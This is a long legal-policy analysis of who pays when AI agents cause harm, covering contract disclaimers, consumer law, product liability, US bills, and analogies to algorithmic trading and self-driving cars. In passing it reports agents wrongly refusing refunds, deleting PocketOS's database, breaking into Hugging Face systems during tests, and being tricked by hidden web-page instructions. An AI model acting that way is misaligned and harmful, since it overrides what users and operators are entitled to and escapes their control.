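The contract therefore usually determines which of the two companies bears the cost, as far as the law allows. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the CMA can make the shop compensate its customers, and the provider's liability cap may then prevent the shop from recovering much of the money. Conversely, if the White House made a provider remedy damage caused by a customer's agent, a provider with an indemnity as broad as Anthropic's might try to recover the cost from the customer.

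## Do disclaimers protect providers when someone is harmed?

A disclaimer can divide losses only between the parties who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind a regulator or an injured outsider, such as a burned guest. Courts also refuse to enforce some clauses against customers who did agree to them. A provider's protection therefore depends on whether the claimant is a private customer, a business customer or someone who never agreed to the disclaimer.

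### Private customers

The subscriber whose agent sent $50,000 to a stranger would have a better chance of defeating the disclaimer in Europe than in the United States. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and the supplier cannot exclude or restrict its liability if the content fails to meet these standards. If a court treated the agent as a service, the provider would instead have to use reasonable care and skill. The provider could then cap its liability, but the cap would have to be fair and no lower than the price the consumer paid. A provider cannot avoid these rules by choosing Californian law if the contract is closely connected with the UK.

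An "as is" clause therefore gives a provider little protection against a paying British consumer. But the consumer still has to show that the agent fell below the standard, which depends partly on how the provider described it and what it cost. A provider that warns customers that its $30 agent makes mistakes can argue that a reasonable person would expect it to misread an invoice occasionally.

The Act also has a general fairness test. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms applies much the same test to terms the consumer could not negotiate. An unlimited indemnity from a consumer looks open to challenge under these tests, especially when the company receiving it caps its own liability at $180. A duty to review large payments would probably be easier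 to defend, because the customer would be doing something useful.

US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, a term is unconscionable if the customer had little real choice about it and it is unreasonably one-sided. But companies commonly sell software "as is" in the US, and courts often enforce such clauses, so the American subscriber has a harder case.

These rules cover the contract between the customer and the provider, but a shopping agent also makes contracts with sellers. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers do not want. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an argument by the law professor Christoph Busch that EU consumer law fits these purchases badly because it makes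 sellers disclose information on the assumption that a person will consider it before buying. Busch also warns that hidden instructions on a web page could trick an agent into buying something its user never wanted.

### Mistaken orders under US law

Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under section 14, two automated systems can form a contract for the people who use them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the systems did. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, treat it as well settled that AI agents can form contracts for their users this way. If the homeware shop were in Ohio, the order for lamps could bind it even if the assistant had never seen an approval prompt.

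Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and the site has no confirmation page or other way to correct the error. The customer can cancel the order if they promptly tell the seller, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and have not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

If the customer's own AI agent makes the same mistake, the right probably does not apply, because section 10 covers an error "made by the individual" when dealing with someone else's system. The customer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mainly when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. UNCITRAL's model law has a similar exception.

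A confirmation page also protects people who order for themselves much better than it protects people who order through an agent. Someone who meant to buy 10 lamps can notice the extra zero when the page shows "100 lamps". An agent that has misunderstood its goal may confirm the wrong order, and the seller can then argue that it gave the buyer a chance to correct the mistake.

### Business customers

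The law protects businesses less because they are expected to look after their own interests. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms can generally limit its liability only as far as is reasonable. If the company caps its liability at a fixed sum, the court considers what resources the company had to meet the liability and whether it could have bought insurance. The shop owner could argue that a large AI company could afford to accept liability for much more than a year's fees.

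She could use this argument only if the Act applied to her contract. If the provider's terms specify Californian law, the Act will usually not help a business customer, although a private consumer in the same position would keep the protection of the 2015 Act.

California's Civil Code prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also invalidates clauses that limit damages for wilful injury. But the court left companies free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A provider that honestly supplies an agent that sometimes makes bad decisions will therefore usually keep its contractual cap on damages.

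A business could try to avoid the problem by arguing that the provider was its legal agent, like an estate agent buying a house for a client, and so owed it a duty of loyalty. Stern and Greenwood think such a relationship may exist when the provider itself operates the shopping agent. A court would consider both the terms and how the customer had set up and used the shopping agent.

Stern and Greenwood suggest that providers who want to avoid this duty should describe themselves as independent contractors, but only if customers use the product in a way that fits that description. OpenAI and xAI already do this in their business terms. The argument looks strongest where the provider runs the agent on its own computers and makes most of the choices, and weaker where the customer has chosen the permissions, suppliers and spending limits. So a customer who takes more control to prevent mistakes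 may also weaken this argument.

### Strangers and the value of an indemnity

The disclaimer gives the provider no extra defense against the burned guest's claim. The provider can still argue, for example, that it was not careless or that its agent did not cause the injury.

The indemnity matters only if the provider has to pay. Suppose the guest wins £60,000 from the provider, which also spends £20,000 on lawyers. Under a broad indemnity, the provider can claim £80,000 from the shop. If the shop can pay only £15,000 before it goes bankrupt, the provider bears the other £65,000. An indemnity from a small shop is therefore worth much less than one from a bank, so the provider has some reason to make its product safe for small customers even if the contract shifts all the liability to them.

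If the shop pays the guest instead, the liability cap limits how much the shop can recover from the provider. So disclaimers have more effect on who finally bears the loss than on whether an injured stranger can sue.

### Air Canada and Google

The best-known case about responsibility for an AI system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

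Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal the relevant ones. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have worked, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

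In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Google's argument resembles the clauses that require customers to review an agent's work. It is particularly weak when the summary harms someone other than the reader. One of Google's summaries falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and readers' ability to check it did not protect him. His Ontario lawsuit was still under way when Schneier wrote about it in June. Schneier also acknowledged that the German ruling might not hold.

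These rulings do not show that a provider is responsible for what its customers' agents do, because Air Canada operated its own chatbot and Google both provides and operates its summaries. Schneier concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. By that reasoning, the shop should be liable to the guest, and whether the shop can recover anything from its provider is a separate question.

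Both cases also concern statements. A reader can sometimes disbelieve a false statement before it does harm, but a deletion or a payment takes effect regardless of what anyone believes. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there were few precedents for deciding who pays for damage caused by rogue agents.

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* comes a little closer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's claim against Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen applications, go ahead. The judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law if they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling came early in the case and concerned narrower software than today's AI agents, but it shows that a provider can face a claim from somebody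 affected by its customer's decisions, regardless of the terms of its contract with that customer.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

On 9 December 2026, a more general law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, starts to cover products placed on the market. It treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product. A person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

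The directive makes this easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules could matter a great deal to someone injured by an agent who cannot inspect its model.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. Nor does it owe less when someone else's mistake contributed to the damage, as when an agent's defect and an assistant's careless approval together injure a customer. But a court could reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so someone hurt by their own agent might receive less if they ignored its warnings.

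The main limitation is the kinds of damage it covers. Only people can claim, and only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or for damage to property or data. Property that people use exclusively for their profession does not count, and neither does data that they use professionally. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. Here is how it would apply to some of the harms discussed so far, assuming they happened in the EU after it took effect:

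| Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A guest's burn | Yes, if a defect in the lamp or the agent caused it |
| $50,000 paid to the wrong person | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| PocketOS's deleted customer database | No, because it was a company's business data |
| Family photographs deleted by an agent | Yes, unless the owner can recover them free of charge |

The guest would probably find it easier to prove that the lamp was defective than that the agent was. If the maker was outside the EU, the business that imported the lamps would also be liable to the guest. By choosing a cheaper supplier abroad, the agent might therefore have made the shop a strictly liable importer, perhaps without the owner realising it.

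The directive's ban on disclaimers protects the injured person but does not prevent businesses from dividing the cost among themselves afterwards. A provider that compensated the guest might still claim the money back from the shop under an indemnity, to the extent national law allows. The directive therefore protects operators less than the ban might suggest.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

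Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would be even less likely to succeed in California. Since January 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, warns that organisations whose agents can access outside systems may have a legal problem they do not know about.

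AB 316 removes the defence of blaming the agent, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. After a bad order, for example, the provider could blame the owner for giving the agent too much authority, and the owner could blame the provider for a badly designed approval prompt.

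### Harms for which no one may be liable

In some cases nobody may be liable, so the provider would not need a disclaimer. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The gap arises because different laws require different kinds of human wrongdoing. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove if an agent broke into a computer without anyone telling it to. Claims for negligence and vicarious liability may also fail if the provider and the operator took reasonable care and no employee did anything wrong.

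One way to close the gap is to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been unlawful if a human had done it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and argues that it will become harder to apply as agents do things no human could do. A judge can easily imagine a person sending a defamatory email, but would find it harder to imagine a person erasing their own memory or letting someone else inspect their neural activity (both adapted from the paper's examples).

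Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that consumer protection law and state tort law could already make companies accountable, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. But he agreed that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

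Weil is right that a gap exists, but it probably covers fewer incidents than his warning suggests. In the Hugging Face case, perhaps nobody intended the break-in, but OpenAI resumed its tests two days after a serious alert. A court could find that careless without deciding what the agents intended. The hardest cases will be those where an agent does serious damage even though everyone took sensible precautions. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct.

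### The AI LEAD Act

Several proposals in the US Congress would change who pays, but only one, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), directly restricts the clauses in providers' terms. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025. The part on "unconscionable liability limitations" would bar developers from using a contract to waive a customer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm their products cause. Courts would not enforce terms that broke this rule.

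The bill's ban on ruling out courts and procedures seems likely to affect clauses that require arbitration or prohibit class actions. The bill's effect on liability caps is less certain because it does not define "unreasonably". A $180 cap on a $50,000 loss looks unreasonable, but a court might accept a $5 million cap that two large companies had negotiated. The bill does not mention customers' indemnities by name, but one that made the customer repay everything the developer owed would have much the same effect as a limit on liability.

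Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. They would also be strictly liable for products whose defects made them unreasonably dangerous. Someone alleging a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The burned guest could argue, for example, that the approval prompt should have shown the name of the lamps' maker and that the shop had never bought from it.

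Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial losses, so it could help the subscriber who lost $50,000. But it gives individuals and government lawyers the right to sue, which might exclude a company such as PocketOS.

Operators would be liable under the bill only if they substantially changed the product or intentionally misused it. Using it as the developer intended would not count as either. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator could have to pay in its place, but could then try to recover the money from the developer. Under most providers' terms, the operator indemnifies the provider instead.

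The bill protects operators a little too much. An operator who switched off every approval prompt and gave her agent a payment card with no spending limit would be careless, but she might not have "intentionally misused" the product. The bill doesn't address ordinary carelessness by operators. State negligence law might fill that gap, since the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

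### Other proposals in Congress

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would deal only with hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main US hacking law to make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

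The operator's test is easier to pass, which seems right because the shop owner may not know that her agent can break into a computer, while a developer can test for this ability before selling the product. Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties, so a disclaimer would give little protection to a developer that ignored the danger. But the bill would not cover the unsafe lamps or the misdirected payment, because neither involved hacking.

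Sources differ on how far the proposal has got. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, while the opening of Hawley's 1 October press release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, only announces it.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This could close the gap that worries Weil. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, so it would more obviously benefit the guest than the shop owner.

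Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS reports that developers would have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications in return.

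Under the Lummis bill, a doctor who has to answer for an AI system's mistakes would at least know more about how it works. But knowledge is only one of the four conditions of oversight, and a published specification would not help the doctor stop a mistake in time. A shopkeeper would also learn less from the specification than a specialist would.

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, although members can reintroduce it. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

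### A model bill on forced indemnities

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, has written a bill for legislators to adopt. According to its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer of a frontier model. It would also bar forced arbitration and waivers of liability. The institute argues that frontier developers push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

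The bill targets a weakness in rules such as the EU directive, which leave a provider free to pass the cost of a claim to its business customer. It also exempts deployers and end users from its new liability. But it covers only catastrophes, such as events that kill at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. The harm could build up over twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents might qualify, but few of the mistakes that worry an ordinary operator would come close to those thresholds.

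It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. Developers of covered models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

### The case against making providers pay

The Trump administration opposes new safety rules but supports holding AI companies liable under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. Relying on existing law would avoid writing detailed rules for products that are changing quickly, but it leaves customers and providers waiting for courts to decide who pays. Reason (2025) noted that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides could soon clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of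 care. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court has allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects to leaving the matter to the states. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argues that conflicting state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because people have not yet settled how to use AI responsibly. Weil replies that blocking state rules could stop accountability that had begun to develop and leave nothing in its place.

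Frazier's concern about small developers is reasonable, since a large company can more easily afford a lawsuit in every state, and a federal rule could reduce that problem. But this concern is a weaker argument for the disclaimers, because many of the customers who accept them are small businesses too. Even Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which compares supporters of AI liability with the well-meaning tort reformers of earlier generations, asks whether users with little technical expertise should bear all these risks.

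Several Republican senators worry more about competition with China. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst said the US must keep innovating and avoid falling behind, and Rick Scott made a similar argument. Greater liability might make American companies release some agents more slowly or charge more for them. But if the provider isn't liable, the shop owner or the injured guest pays for the loss instead, and neither can improve the model.

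Supporters of liability argue that it would give companies a direct financial incentive to identify risks and build protections before release (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The same argument applies to operators, however. If the provider had to pay for every bad order, the owner would have less reason to set a spending limit or check a new supplier. A law could address this by reducing her compensation when she ignored a precaution the product offered.

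## How did the law handle fast trading systems and self-driving cars?

Before shops could buy AI agents, share trading and driving already involved machines that people could not reliably supervise. Trading regulators still held the firm that sends an order responsible for it, but also made the firm install automatic limits. The UK has passed a law under which the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car will usually not be guilty of an offence if the car drives badly. Drivers of cars with less capable automation still have to watch the road, and in 2025 a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the carmaker and a driver who had looked away.

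### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described how the failure happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

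Knight had an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete, but a 2005 change had disabled this check. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server started the old function and kept sending orders long after Knight had bought or sold what its customers wanted.

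In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight's monitoring tool didn't display limits, send alerts or block orders. The tool "relied entirely on human monitoring", according to the SEC, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

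Knight's engineers then searched for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send bad orders too. They could have disconnected the router, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it lost in an average 70 seconds. It already had a much stronger reason to be careful, because it bore the trading loss itself. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by accidentally using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders. Presumably it thought a huge loss very unlikely. Many operators of AI agents probably think the same, so liability alone may not get them to install good controls.

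### The SEC's market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Investors generally reach an exchange through a broker, whose identifier appears on their orders. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers bypass the broker's systems and send orders under its identifier.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC was concerned that brokers, who were legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers, might not know what their customers were doing or be able to stop them. Some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC's example was a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

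An AI provider that relies on operators' promises to supervise is in some ways like these brokers. The main difference is that the brokers were legally responsible for what their customers did, whereas a disclaimer makes the customer responsible. But in both cases, the responsible party may lack the controls it needs. The SEC dealt with this by requiring the brokers to have those controls.

The rule's text, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to:

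- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- give the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The staff still watch, but the limits apply before an order reaches the market and do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may by contract assign some checks on compliance with trading rules to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to do them, but the first broker keeps all its legal obligations.

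The rule was already in force when Knight failed, so requiring controls did not guarantee that they worked. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they functioned as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply.

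Still, if Knight had connected a firm-wide limit to its router, the router would have stopped trading at that limit, even if nobody had yet worked out what was wrong.

### The EU's stop function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, produced each order.

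Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. Knight's system traded so fast that, even with a good stop button, the firm would have had large losses if staff had taken ten minutes to press it. The EU regulation therefore also requires precautions before an algorithm starts. A firm must test it away from the live market and limit the price, value and number of its orders. Someone chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live trading system, and such a review might have caught the server Knight missed.

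A firm that buys trading software remains "fully responsible" for meeting these requirements. A defender of AI disclaimers could fairly cite this as a precedent, because it makes the business using the software responsible. But the same article requires the firm to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) adds in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm's contracts should let it suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The briefing is not binding, but a firm whose supplier refused these terms would have trouble showing that it was in control. The homeware shop's owner, by contrast, can accept responsibility for an agent without any information about how it works.

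ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block rejects an order that exceeds a limit, and a trader cannot override it, even with someone else's permission, unless the firm first reviews the limit. A soft block only warns the trader, who can then continue. ESMA recommends requiring an active step to get past the warning, such as re-entering the order's details. By this standard, most approval prompts for AI agents are weak soft blocks, since the shop's assistant can dismiss one with a tap.

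ESMA says the EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a trader approves each order, as long as an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing. The firm still needs the limits those rules require, with human approval as an extra safeguard.

It is harder to establish how well the limits work. After Nordic share prices suddenly crashed in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls and found that most firms had adopted limits, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". This is decent evidence that the rules changed what firms do, but it does not show how many accidents the limits prevented.

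### AI agents that trade shares

On 27 May 2026, the US broker Robinhood (2026) launched accounts in which customers' own AI agents can trade. It says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. In its *Agentic Trading overview*, Robinhood warns that AI strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". But in the next paragraph, it makes the customer responsible for monitoring positions and "ensuring the agent is operating as intended".

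One useful limit at Robinhood is that the agent can trade only in a separate account, although it can see all of the customer's accounts. A cautious customer can therefore put $500 in that account and keep the rest of their savings elsewhere. Other brokers have taken similar precautions. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* summarises a study in which none of the products reviewed let an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer a client's money.

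The market access rule probably would not protect this customer from a foolish agent. Its limits are meant to stop orders that threaten the broker or the market. An agent that put the whole $500 into one failing company would send a small, correctly priced order, and the broker would have no reason to reject it.

It is also unclear whether the broker owes the customer anything more. In June, members of Congress Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties, and what the agent's developer might owe. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, reminds firms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its rules still apply when they use AI, but this does not settle what happens when the customer brings the agent. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), written by lawyers, predicts that the developer, the broker and the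 customer will dispute responsibility for harm, possibly for years.

They also point out that some trading offences depend on intent. For example, US law prohibits "spoofing", which means placing an order intending to cancel it. If an agent did this without being told to, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone who had the necessary intent. Robinhood's disclaimer would not solve that problem, because a customer can accept the risk of an agent's trades without intending them.

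### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

For self-driving cars, the UK Parliament relieved the person in the driving seat of some responsibility. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching in case they need to intervene. The government assesses this for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. Each authorisation must specify where and when the self-driving feature meets the test and how to turn it on and off, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

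Someone who is in a position to take control while an authorised feature drives the car is its "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity does not excuse someone who is unfit or unqualified to drive, and the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as keeping the car roadworthy.

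When a self-driving car needs its user to take over, for example because it is about to leave the motorway, it issues a transition demand. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the road safety charity PACTS, defines this as a timed demand that the user take control. The user keeps the immunity until the time runs out. After that, they can be prosecuted like any other driver, even if they have not touched the wheel.

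The Act also protects people who take over too late to avoid an accident the car causes. Suppose the car steers towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. The user commits no offence if the collision results from what the car did and they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that half-second. This is much fairer than expecting someone to correct a failing car with almost no warning, as Uber's driver in Tempe had to.

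Transition demands could still create a moral crumple zone. If the car gives enough warning, the user could be the only one left to blame, as with the autopilots Elish discussed. The user may have been reading for an hour when the demand arrives, and will have had less practice at driving than people who drive every day. The Act's fairness will depend partly on how long users get to respond and on what the car does if they don't.

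The law firm SHMA's summary, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives itself. If the vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. These duties are mainly to a regulator, and the user's immunity is from prosecution, so neither the duties nor the immunity determines who compensates an injured cyclist. The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally makes the car's insurer pay the victim and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

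Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the section defining a user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law, according to the version published that August. The government has to bring many of the Act's provisions into force separately. In June 2025, it said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The immunity will not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control a car's speed but need a driver to supervise them at all times. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and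 severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what Tesla has to pay:

| Damages against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
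| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in cars. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, particularly since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment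 or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the figures above, that limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

Punitive damages make up 82% of the total, which strengthens the argument about punishment. If the court removed them but left the rest of the verdict alone, Tesla would owe $42.6 million and would still be partly responsible for a crash that an attentive driver could have prevented.

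Telling customers to supervise an AI product may not protect its provider when someone else gets hurt. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to watch the road for McGee, just as the shop's guest never agreed to check its lamp orders. The jury could find both the driver and the company that designed the system at fault.

But the verdict is only one jury's view of one crash, and the appeal court may reverse it. It also concerns physical injuries, for which product liability law is better developed than for the financial losses that AI agents often cause. In one respect, the assistant who approved the lamps has a better excuse than McGee, who could have seen the danger by looking up. The assistant could not have learned from the approval prompt that the lamps came from an unknown maker.

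### Applying these rules to AI agents

Trading firms can meet demanding rules partly because they are licensed professionals. The EU requires them to employ enough people who understand their algorithms, and to give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge the people who run those algorithms. The homeware shop has only an owner and an assistant, so a rule that made them test their agent and write an annual report on its controls would probably just lead them to stop using it.

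Trading errors are also easier for software to recognise. A share has a market price, so a broker can reject an order priced far from it. The broker can also measure the total size of a customer's orders. For the shop, a spending limit would stop an order for 10,000 lamps and a duplicate check would catch the same order placed twice, but neither would stop an ordinary order for unsafe lamps. At PocketOS, the agent sent a single valid request to delete a storage volume, so a limit on the number or size of its requests might not have blocked it.

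One advantage of a broker's limits is that the broker doesn't need to understand the customer's algorithm, and this could carry over to AI agents. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, could similarly delay a deletion without knowing why the agent requested it. A bank can refuse a payment over a set amount. Companies in this position often disclaim responsibility for agents that their customers bring, but US brokers cannot use a contract to escape their duty to control the orders they send to an exchange.

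The comparison with self-driving cars fails mainly because regulators can authorise a car for a defined use. They can test whether it drives safely on a motorway, and the legal standard can be the driving of a careful and competent person. A general-purpose agent, however, might order lamps in the morning and prepare the payroll in the afternoon. A regulator who had tested it thoroughly on ordering lamps would still know little about how well it prepares the payroll.

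Agents could hand over to a person more easily than cars can, though. A car on a motorway cannot wait an hour for its user to finish reading and work out what is happening, but an agent can often leave an order unfinished until somebody has time to look at it. This works only if the agent, or the software around it, detects that help is needed, which the agent at PocketOS did not do.

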